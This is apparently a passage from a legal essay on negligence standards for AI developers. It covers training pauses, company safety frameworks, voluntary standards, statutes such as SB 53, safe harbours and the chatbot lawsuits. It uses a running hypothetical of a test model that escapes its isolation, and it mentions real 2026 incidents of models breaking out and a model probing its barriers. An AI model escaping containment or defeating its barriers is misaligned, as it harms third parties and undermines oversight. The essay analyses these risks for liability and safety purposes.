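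Anthropic disclosed its next pause in October, in the filing for its stock market listing. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

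Only nine months earlier, in February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### Feasibility and custom

The pauses are strong evidence that an AI developer can stop work. Two of the largest companies halted major parts of their work for periods of eleven days to more than six weeks, and both stayed in business. A competitor would struggle to convince a jury that it could not have stopped a single test.

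These pauses are weaker evidence of a custom. Two companies stopped different activities, for periods they chose themselves, within about five months. Anthropic's revised policy also suggests that Anthropic regarded a pause as its own choice, not as something every careful developer must do. Establishing a custom would take more companies and more time. But a plaintiff who relies on Hand's actual holding in *The T.J. Hooper* needs only one developer that stopped in circumstances where the defendant carried on.

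Most of these pauses, though, came after a company's own models had got out or broken into someone else's systems, which is a problem for her. The pauses are evidence of how developers respond to a known failure, but the cold-storage firm may need to show that a careful developer would have stopped before any failure, when a technician saw something odd.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is better evidence for that purpose because no incident prompted it, but it fits the cold-storage case poorly. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the delay reported in the filing as a way to strengthen safeguards against theft of the model's weights, a hazard developers have long recognised. Amodei later said the delay was also meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions.

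Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so nobody can check that the pause happened. This matters less in court than in public debate, because a plaintiff who relied on the delay could ask a judge to order Anthropic to produce its schedules and could question its managers under oath.

### Repairs made after the accident

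Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning by showing that the defendant stopped work or changed its methods after her injury, if that step would have made the injury less likely. Most states have a similar rule.

One reason is that companies might put off repairs if every repair counted as an admission of fault. Another is that a repair proves little about earlier carelessness, because people learn even from accidents that nobody could have prevented. In an English railway case of 1869, Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

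The bar covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury, and most federal courts apply it only to measures that the defendant took. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack, it could not use the September pause to prove that OpenAI had been careless in July. But if another developer's model ruined the frozen stock in November, the storage firm could use OpenAI's pause against that developer, because the pause came before the firm's injury and a different company made it. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident, because finding the cause is not itself a repair.

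A court may still admit evidence of a barred measure for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant denies it. So if a developer tells the jury it could not have halted the run, the jury may hear that it halted every similar run the following week. The developer can avoid this by conceding that it could have halted the run.

Developers are more likely to argue that stopping was possible but unwise. *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997), a decision of Maryland's highest court, suggests that this argument does not put feasibility in dispute. Doctors took a heart patient off a blood thinner before an operation, an emergency delayed the operation, and he died. The hospital then began keeping such patients on the drug until they went to the operating room. The court held that the jury should not hear about the change, because the surgeon had judged continuing the drug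 too risky and had never claimed it was impossible. Other courts read feasibility more broadly, so a developer's lawyer would have to word this argument carefully.

### The advantage to rivals

The main objection to requiring a pause is that competitors gain from it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

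Under the Hand formula, whether a developer should pause work depends on whose costs count as the burden. In a hypothetical example, a two-week pause would leave $30 million worth of computers and staff idle, cost users $5 million by delaying a better model, and shift $200 million of profit to rivals. It would also let the developer fix a flaw, cutting the chance of a $5 billion loss from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent and so reducing the expected loss by $40 million. If the burden is everything the developer loses, it is $230 million, and the developer may carry on. If the burden is the cost to society, it is only $35 million, because the $200 million just moves between companies, and the developer should pause.

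The second reading is more convincing. If a company could count business lost to less careful rivals as part of the burden of stopping, the least careful firm would in effect set the standard for all, which *The T.J. Hooper* was meant to prevent. The same standard of care applies to rivals, so a competitor facing the same danger ought to pause too. But a jury weighing the burden will naturally think first of the precaution's cost to the defendant, and no court has settled the point for AI.

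A developer has a better argument if its pause would also create new risks for the public. Suppose, in the example, that customers would move to a rival with weaker safeguards, raising the chance of an equally large disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The pause would then remove only $30 million of risk on balance, less than its $35 million burden. A court should take this argument seriously but ask for evidence of where the customers would go and how the rival's safeguards compare. It should be more sceptical of a general claim that a worse developer will get ahead, because any developer could make that claim about any precaution.

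Anthropic's share price is little help in measuring the cost of the delay. The 15.9 per cent rise on the day of Amodei's essay is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, because the filing had disclosed it a month earlier. Tech Trenches also points out that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that same day.

Amodei wants legislation that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability until their safety measures improve. A law that bound every competitor in its jurisdiction would remove much of the disadvantage American companies face when they pause, but foreign developers outside that jurisdiction would still have an advantage.

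The objection is much weaker when the precaution is to stop one test. On the Deepwater Horizon, repeating the pressure test would have delayed a single job by a few hours. The cold-storage developer needed only to suspend one run while someone traced the traffic, and no rival would have gained a noticeable lead. The storage firm would still have to prove that the technician could have stopped the run before the code reached its freezers.

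## AI developers' own policies, voluntary standards and statutes

The cold-storage developer might have its own rule about when to stop a test. Many AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. If this developer had promised in its framework to halt any test run with unexplained outgoing traffic, the storage firm would not need to rely on a rule from oil drilling. It could show the jury the framework and ask why the developer had not followed it.

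### A company's own rules

Courts usually let a jury hear about a company's internal rules, but those rules do not define reasonable care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store. The jury saw parts of the store manual about spills, and the trial judge told jurors that breaking those rules tended to show the degree of care Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary. The customer won, but the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the legal test is objective and the instruction let jurors apply Wal-Mart's own opinion of proper care instead. A company may ask more of its staff than the law does, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping the shop tidy.

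Hurwitz and Lu cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006) for the point that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases risk. In that case, a paving company's written policy required a working reversing alarm on every truck. A driver whose truck was missing its alarm reversed into a police officer at a work site and killed him. Prosecutors charged the company with motor vehicle homicide, which in Massachusetts requires only ordinary negligence. The state's highest court upheld the conviction and accepted the breach of company policy as evidence of negligence.

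The cold-storage firm could use the framework to prove that the developer had thought about escapes and considered a safeguard practical, but not that the law required the safeguard. A jury might still give the framework more weight than a shop manual, because a developer would build a second barrier around a test environment for safety rather than tidiness. The developer could answer that it had wanted to reassure customers and regulators and so had promised more than was necessary.

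If plaintiffs can use every strict rule against the company that wrote it, lawyers will advise companies to write weak ones. *Wright* reduces this danger because a company that breaks an unusually strict rule can still win by showing that it took reasonable care. Having no rule is also risky, because a developer without a written procedure for unexplained traffic has less to show the jury, and the plaintiff can compare it with a competitor that has a clear one.

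The reply is weaker against vague wording. A lawyer can change "we will stop the run" to "we may consider stopping the run", and the company still has a policy to show the jury. If competitors make the same change, the plaintiff has no stricter policy to compare it with. Developers do revise their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, although the revised terms suggest it was more concerned about competition than lawsuits.

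### Promises that others rely on

Under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, a person with no duty to protect others can acquire one by starting to protect them. The usual illustration is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a lighthouse's light had gone out. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

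Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts typically require the plaintiff to show reliance on the undertaking or an increase in risk, so an ambitious safety programme is not enough by itself. Their example is the *Syngenta* corn litigation, brought by American farmers who lost money after China rejected shipments containing a genetically modified variety it had not approved. The farmers argued that Syngenta, the seed company, had undertaken to follow an industry policy on launching new varieties. In 2017 a federal court in Kansas rejected that theory in a case about purely economic loss. The farmers' ordinary negligence claim went to trial later that year, and the jury awarded $217.7 million.

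The storage firm would have trouble showing either reliance or increased danger. It had probably never read the developer's framework and so had not relied on it. If the developer promised a second barrier and never built it, the firm was in no more danger than if the developer had promised nothing.

The storage firm would have a stronger claim if someone else had relied on the developer's promise. Suppose the developer rented its test machines from a cloud company and told it, "We watch all outgoing traffic ourselves." If the cloud company then switched off its own alarm and the developer stopped watching, the promise would have left the storage firm with less protection than before. American law can recognise a duty in that situation even if the injured person never heard of the promise.

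Under this doctrine, the wording of a framework therefore matters less than what others did because of it. A developer's specific assurance to a hospital, cloud company or government agency is more likely to create a duty than a general statement on its website that it takes safety seriously.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance on how an organisation should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 later that year. It covers similar topics, and auditors can certify that a company meets it. Both documents mainly concern how a company runs its safety work. A certificate shows that the company has a system for assessing risks and recording decisions,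 not that a particular model is safe or that one barrier is enough.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) claim in *Catastrophic Liability* that "voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through existing tort law", though in the next sentence they more cautiously call this force "potential legal weight". They argue that American courts consider what is reasonable, not just what is common, so a good standard can count against a developer that ignores it even if few developers follow it.

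*The T.J. Hooper*, the main authority here, leaves the final decision on due care to the court, so it does not make a voluntary standard binding. The cases that Hurwitz and Lu collected suggest that AI standards will mostly enter court as evidence. An expert might use the NIST framework to explain what a competent process looks like or show that a precaution was feasible. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), for example, a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider ISO standards when judging due care but declined to instruct them that violating one was automatically a breach.

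Evidence presented in court can still change what firms do. Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and cautious doctors considered them more a toy than a tool. Courts were admitting X-ray pictures by 1897. As Hurwitz and Lu recount, surgeons were soon advised to use X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves in a lawsuit, and the practice became standard. If juries keep hearing that a careful developer follows the NIST framework, developers may likewise adopt it before any court requires it.

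Either party can also challenge a standard by asking who wrote it. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted evidence about who sat on a standards committee and whether they represented a broad enough range of interests. An AI committee made up mostly of developers' employees would invite the same challenge. A standard that developers wrote for themselves is close to an industry custom.

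In some cases, the jury might not see a certificate of compliance. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), a case about a scaffold, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not use compliance with industry or government standards to defend a design in a strict liability claim. The court reasoned that compliance is evidence about the manufacturer's conduct, not about the product. Negligence depends on the manufacturer's conduct, so the same evidence would normally be admissible in a negligence claim.

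Certification also produces records that can help either side in court. Suppose the cold-storage developer shows the jury its ISO certificate, and the storage firm's lawyer asks for the risk assessments behind it. If the assessments list flaws in isolation software as a serious risk and record that a manager rejected a cheap traffic alarm, the certificate has helped the plaintiff. But if they show that the developer compared several alarms and had good reason to think its existing one would catch an escape, they are better evidence of care than the certificate.

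### The driving-automation standard in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A 2025 Florida trial over a fatal Tesla crash shows how much a technical standard can help a defendant. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

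Tesla wanted to tell the jury about SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers standard that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla's system was level 2, so the standard supported its argument that McGee was responsible for watching the road. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude J3016 as unfairly prejudicial. She refused because she did "not find any undue prejudice", according to the order that Hurwitz and Lu quote.

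In that ruling, the judge allowed Tesla to use the standard but did not hold that a level 2 system is reasonably safe if its driver has been told to pay attention. J3016 is a vocabulary that describes who does what at each level, and it does not specify how a manufacturer should make sure that a driver keeps watching. A plaintiff could even use the classification to argue that, if the system is safe only under constant supervision, the manufacturer has a strong reason to check that the driver is supervising it and to avoid a name that suggests supervision is unnecessary.

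In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, leaving defective design and failure to warn for trial. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

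Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Curley reported on 9 November that Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness and asking the court to throw out the verdict (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

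The case is only a partial guide to negligence claims against AI developers, because the jury decided product liability claims about a driver-assistance system and inattentive drivers were a familiar hazard. But a developer that plans to rely on the NIST framework or an ISO certificate should expect similar treatment. The judge will probably let the jury hear that evidence, and the jury may still find against the developer.

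### What the statutes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

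This last requirement connects company policies to voluntary standards. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck Corp.* (2013), where a company's references to outside safety standards in its documents supported an inference that it considered those standards relevant. Similarly, a developer that tells California how it uses the NIST framework will find it hard to convince a jury that the framework is irrelevant to its work.

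New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU AI Act, the broadest of these laws, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

| Law | What developers must do | Duty owed to victims | Presumption or safe harbour |
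|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents | None stated; the Attorney General seeks penalties | None |
| California SB 813 (2026) | Nothing compulsory; they may hire auditors whom the state has recognised | None | None; an audit is relevant evidence |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, in force January 2027) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | None stated; the Attorney General seeks penalties | None |
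| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | None of its own | Following official EU standards creates a presumption of compliance with the Act, not of reasonable care |

SB 813 came closest to changing the standard of care. According to the digest preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the California Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

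The legislature removed the presumption from SB 813 before the governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but developers do not have to hire one. Under section 8898.4, the law does not create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, and an audit performed under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author. The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing auditors.

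The enacted sentence on audits does little more than apply the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. It could help a developer put a favourable audit before the jury over an opponent's objection, but a plaintiff can cite the same audit if the developer ignored its warnings. The law's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, may matter more. If they agree on what makes a good containment test, plaintiffs will have a benchmark that the industry helped to write.

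Another California statute, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The cold-storage developer could not use that defence, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or could not have foreseen the escape.

In Europe the more important law for victims is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. A breach of the AI Act might trigger this presumption in some cases. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used solely for business, so it would not help the owner of a commercial cold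 store. A separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

### Breaking a statute

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute is itself a breach of the standard of care if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of accident that happened. The statute doesn't have to mention lawsuits. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving after dark without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that his unexcused failure to carry lights was negligence in itself, which counted against his widow's claim. The jury could not excuse the omission just because jurors thought it was reasonable.

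The same court refused to go so far in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). A patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. He had broken the law, but the missing licence did not prove that he had treated her carelessly, so she needed evidence about the treatment itself.

Much of SB 53 is closer to *Brown* than to *Martin*. A developer that publishes its framework late has broken the law, but the delay does not weaken its isolation software. The duty to follow the framework is different. If the framework requires two independent barriers around models with strong hacking skills, and the developer tests such a model behind only one, the storage firm could argue that this violation led directly to its loss.

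In California, a successful argument of this kind creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. The developer would have two good arguments that the presumption should not arise at all. First, the frameworks that SB 53 requires address catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident. A cold store full of spoiled food is far below that level. Second, the legislature gave enforcement to the Attorney General, not private plaintiffs. If the court accepted either argument, the storage firm could still offer the broken promise as ordinary evidence of negligence, as in *Todesca*.

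Complying with SB 53 would not protect a developer from a negligence claim, just as complying with other regulations seldom settles a negligence case. The statute lets each company write much of its own framework, so if compliance were a complete defence, a company could secure that defence most easily by promising the least.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can remove a tort claim altogether. This is called preemption, and it happens when Congress says so expressly, when state liability conflicts with federal law, or when federal law leaves no room for state law in the field. Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions show where the line falls when Congress has not been explicit:

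- In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint while the technology developed. The court held that a state negligence rule requiring airbags would defeat that plan, so her claim failed.
- In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman died after falling from a boat and being struck by its propeller. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided not to. The court let her husband's claim proceed, because a decision not to regulate did not mean that states had to leave the matter alone.

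To rely on *Geier*, an AI developer would need a federal rule that conflicts with what the plaintiff says it should have done. Voluntary guidance such as the NIST framework is not such a rule. If a federal agency approved several methods of containing a model and deliberately left the choice to developers, a jury might not be able to find a developer negligent for choosing one approved method over another. Executive orders help developers less. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not itself abolish any state's negligence law.

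Congress could settle the matter by statute, and two Senate bills introduced in 2025 take different approaches. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer from civil liability for errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its system, provided the developer publishes specified information about the system and has not been reckless. It would not protect the cold-storage developer, because no professional was using the model when it escaped. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and give injured people a federal claim over defective designs and missing warnings.

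### The argument over safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability, fully or presumptively, if it followed a stated standard. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worries that lawsuits will slow innovation, sets out the case for one in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argues that tort law probably already applies to AI and that judges can extend it without legislation. He also thinks the standard of care for software developers is hard to define. In his view, a developer that does nothing about this may face enormous liability under rules that courts invent after the event.

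Ball considers two compromises. In one, a central regulator sets technical standards, and developers that accept regulation get full protection from liability or a firm cap on it. In the other, companies or a standards body establish best practices, and a company that meets them is effectively protected from lawsuits. Ball likes the flexibility of the second, because a start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices, sell its product anyway and rely on insurance.

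If companies write the practices that protect them, though, custom is again the measure of care, as it was for the railway in *Titus*. The result could be worse than under *Titus*, because a custom at least develops from what many firms do, while a handful of AI companies could agree on a modest list in one meeting and be protected the next day. A court could no longer find that the whole industry had lagged in adopting precautions.

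A list of best practices covers only the hazards its drafters thought of. Suppose a developer has done everything on the list and could spend another $1 million on a general safeguard that would remove $3 million of expected harm to strangers. Under the Hand formula, it must spend the money. Under a complete safe harbour for following the list, it can save the $1 million and leave the strangers to bear the loss. The safe harbour therefore discourages general precautions that would help against hazards missing from the list.

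A legislature could reduce this problem by offering a rebuttable presumption instead of complete protection. Texas law presumes that a product's design is not defective if it met the applicable federal safety standards, but in *Toyota Motor Sales v. Reavis* (2021) the plaintiffs could rebut the presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. The stranger in the example above could still win by showing that the list omitted an obvious and affordable safeguard. The legislature could also add general precautions to the list, such as a duty to investigate near misses, so that a developer could not earn protection just by checking for known dangers.

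Ball prefers contracts, perhaps negotiated by AI systems, that would divide the risk between a developer and its business customers. The developer would gain protection from tort claims by taking part. He says the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the system would probably not cover catastrophes. A reader replied below the essay that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured third party with whom it has no contract. The storage firm is such a third party, and it would have no reason to accept a limit on its claims that two other companies had negotiated unless the law guaranteed that somebody would pay for its stock.

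A fairer exchange might include terms like those for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident but also requires insurance so that victims are compensated quickly. Kierans and colleagues suggest using liability caps to encourage AI developers to accept rigorous certification. A cap backed by insurance leaves a victim with a source of payment up to the limit, whereas a pure safe harbour can leave her with nothing, even if the developer's best practices were poor.

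### The chatbot lawsuits

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided how careful the developer of a general-purpose AI model must be. The best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled on undisclosed terms before the court could rule on that question. The judge had only declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements like this one to slow the development of precedent while encouraging companies to change their practices privately. To avoid a lawsuit, a company may add age checks or better monitoring without a court order. A plaintiff could then cite those changes against a competitor, as with OpenAI's pauses.

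*Raine v. OpenAI* may test the role of a developer's own policies more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, sued in a California state court in August 2025. In October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its published rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users who talk about self-harm. According to the family, OpenAI first instructed the chatbot to refuse such conversations and later instructed it to stay in them. OpenAI denied liability in November. It argued that the teenager had misused the product in breach of its terms, and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

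Under *Wright*, neither version of OpenAI's rules would define reasonable care. But the family could use the earlier version to show that the company knew of the danger and had a stricter response available. OpenAI could reply that ending a conversation with someone in distress may be more dangerous than continuing it, so the change was an attempt to be more careful. A jury would need evidence beyond the two documents about which response works better. Any ruling would concern a hazard that OpenAI had already identified and written rules about.

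## Whether courts can apply other industries' practice to AI developers

When neither a developer's own rules nor the voluntary AI standards cover a hazard, a plaintiff may ask the court to look at how aircraft designers, reactor operators and drilling crews prepare for surprises. Her argument has five premises:

1. AI developers' usual practice does not limit what reasonable care requires.
2. Other industries have workable practices for hazards that nobody has identified.
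3. AI developers work in relevantly similar circumstances.
4. The same practices would reduce the risk from AI at an acceptable cost.
5. A court can state the requirement clearly enough for a jury to apply it.

American law already allows courts to require more care than an industry customarily takes, except where a court treats the defendant as a professional. Engineering practice for reactors, aircraft and oil rigs is evidence that workable precautions against unforeseen hazards exist. A developer's lawyer would therefore focus on whether AI is similar enough to those industries, whether their practices would work for AI, and whether the practices are clear enough to serve as a legal standard.

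### Standards written for somebody else

Courts compare a defendant with others in a similar position. In *Fellers v. St. Louis San Francisco Railway Co*, a negligence case, the court allowed evidence of what others "in the same position as defendant" do in the same circumstances. An AI developer will object that a reactor operator is in a very different position.

Some courts have admitted standards from outside the defendant's trade. Hurwitz and Lu describe *Gillespie v. Edmier* (2019), where an Illinois appeals court treated safety criteria for ladders as relevant to the design of steps on a truck. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), an expert used "equivalent" standards because none covered the machine directly, and a federal court in Missouri left the other side to attack the comparison in front of the jury. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a South Carolina appeals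 court accepted safety standards as evidence of due care even though the school district had never formally adopted them.

Other courts have refused. In *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005), a federal court in Wisconsin would not let an expert use federal workplace-safety rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules bind employers. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* (2015), a federal court in New York rejected the same expert's reliance on workplace rules because he had not shown that manufacturers followed them at the time, but it accepted his analysis under a mechanical engineering standard. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, an Ohio appeals court stopped a toolmaker from using a hammer standard to show that the injured man had misused his hammer, because jurors might have thought that it bound him.

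The courts that refused to apply another industry's standard were mostly concerned about whom it bound. The ladder criteria in *Gillespie* addressed the risk of a foot slipping on a step, which is the same on a truck as on a ladder. A plaintiff suing an AI developer should therefore not tell the jury that the company broke the offshore stop-work rule, which binds drillers. She can more safely use the rule to show that the precaution exists and how it works. Even so, none of these decisions applied a practice across industries as different as nuclear power and software.

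### The microscope test in *Marsh Wood Products*

The best authority for requiring a precaution that nobody in the trade uses is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Marsh Wood Products Co. v. Babcock & Wilcox Co.* (1932). The case arose after a boiler tube that came from a Babcock & Wilcox subsidiary burst in a factory in 1926, seriously burning a worker.

The manufacturer had tested each tube by filling it with water and raising the pressure to 1,000 pounds. Richard McCaffery, a professor of metallurgy, examined steel from near the break under a microscope and found many impurities, including slag, which the pressure test could not have revealed. He testified that good practice in 1926 required a manufacturer to examine samples under a microscope before and during production. He admitted that he knew of no tube maker that did this for every heat (the steel from a single melting).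 Neither the mechanical engineers' specifications nor the state boiler code required it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a jury could still find the manufacturer negligent. The trade's practice was strong evidence in the manufacturer's favour, but manufacturers could not set their own standard of care "by concurring in a careless or dangerous method of manufacture". Chief Justice Rosenberry dissented on this point. He thought ordinary care could not require a test that the witness had never known anyone to use, and he called such a test "theoretical, unworkable, and impracticable".

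McCaffery did not make tubes, but he understood the steel, which was where the defect lay. A computer security expert who testifies about isolation software would be in a similar position. A reactor engineer's expertise would be less relevant, because he knows how to arrange barriers but not how software barriers fail. The storage firm would probably need both witnesses, or one with both kinds of experience.

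### An expert's preferred number in *Howard*

An expert who criticises a whole industry's practice can also fail completely. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels Management Corp* (2012), a California Court of Appeal case, a guest who slipped in a hotel bathtub sued the hotel and Kohler, the tub's maker. The industry standard required a coefficient of friction of at least 0.04 (a higher number means a less slippery surface). Kohler's engineer measured an average of 0.16.

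The guest's expert, Kenneth Solomon, agreed that the tub met the standard but compared a surface at 0.04 to ice or Teflon. He thought 0.30 would be safer and would have recommended something closer to 0.40. His readings from the tub ran from 0.22 to 0.60, so part of its surface exceeded his preferred figure. Kohler showed that its staff tested five tubs a week, regularly replaced the grit they used to roughen the surface, and investigated complaints.

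The California Court of Appeal upheld summary judgment for Kohler. The judges accepted that meeting an industry standard is not a complete defence. But Solomon had only his own opinion to support a higher figure, and the guest had not shown that Kohler knew, or should have known, of a danger that the standard did not cover.

The precedents the court relied on favor AI developers. In two earlier California cases, plaintiffs sued blood banks for not running tests that no other American blood bank was using. They lost because a single expert may not "second-guess an entire profession". Those were professional negligence cases, and the court in *Howard* acknowledged that a manufacturer's standard of care is different, but it judged expert evidence in the same way.

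McCaffery supported his opinion better than Solomon did. He pointed to the impurities beside the break, named a method for finding them and explained why the usual test could not find them. An expert who says that AI developers should use a safety factor of 1.5 because aircraft designers do would be repeating Solomon's mistake. Her testimony would be much closer to McCaffery's if she examined the isolation software, reproduced the escape and showed that an alarm sold at the time would have detected it.

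Trial judges also exclude experts who mention a standard without applying it. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), where a federal court in Kentucky for that reason excluded an expert's opinion about warnings. In *Norris v. Excel Industries* (2015), a federal court in Virginia gave no weight to a 1974 criticism of an older version of the standard at issue. Age is less of a problem for the practices an AI plaintiff would borrow, since all of them were in use long before frontier models existed. The parties would argue about when a competent developer should have seen that those practices applied to its own work.

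### How closely the practices fit AI

Whether another industry is similar enough to AI development depends on the practice in question, because each practice relies on different facts. A court has little reason to apply the aircraft designer's safety factor to AI developers, because they lack measurements as reliable as those aircraft designers use.

Barriers and alarms around a test environment depend on how computers and networks work, which is much the same whoever owns them. Security companies already study live computer viruses on isolated machines, so a plaintiff may not need to draw on an industry as different as nuclear power. Reviewing precursors to accidents mainly requires records, which a developer running its own tests can keep.

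Stopping work suits a test run better than a released product. When a drilling crew stops, the oil stays in the ground, but when a developer switches off a released model, a hospital may lose a tool it is using. The developer could reasonably require stronger evidence before withdrawing a model from customers than before halting an experiment.

The clearest difference is that an AI model, unlike a reactor, can look for a way past its barriers, and a model that has found a flaw in one may have the skill to find a flaw in another. In an invented example, two barriers each fail in 1 test in 100. If they fail independently, like the reactor's, both fail in only 1 test in 10,000. But if a model that defeats the first has a 1 in 5 chance of defeating the second, both fail in 1 test in 500. The second barrier still cuts the number of escapes to a fifth, which may easily justify its cost, but an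 expert who promised the jury a hundredfold improvement would be wrong.

### Whether the practices would reduce the risk

A developer can object that AI has almost no accident record from which to learn what works. Hurwitz and Lu observe that law and engineering standards usually develop after experience with accidents, whereas AI standards have appeared before it. American railways had accidents for decades before a trade association drew up standards for couplers and brakes and federal law adopted them.

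The objection is strong against a detailed technical rule but weaker against a practice for finding out what goes wrong. The NRC began scoring accident precursors because reactors had so few serious accidents to study. AI also has some record to study since the intrusions of 2026, and conventional software has a long history of security failures.

The developer can also object that nobody has a physical theory of how AI models fail. An engineer who knows why metal cracks can calculate what extra thickness will achieve, but nobody can calculate what a large model will do in the same way. However, several of the borrowed precautions, such as an alarm on outgoing traffic, do not depend on predicting the model. The objection is much more persuasive against a demand that the developer change how the model behaves, for example by training it never to probe for weaknesses, because experts may not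 know whether such training would reliably prevent that behavior.

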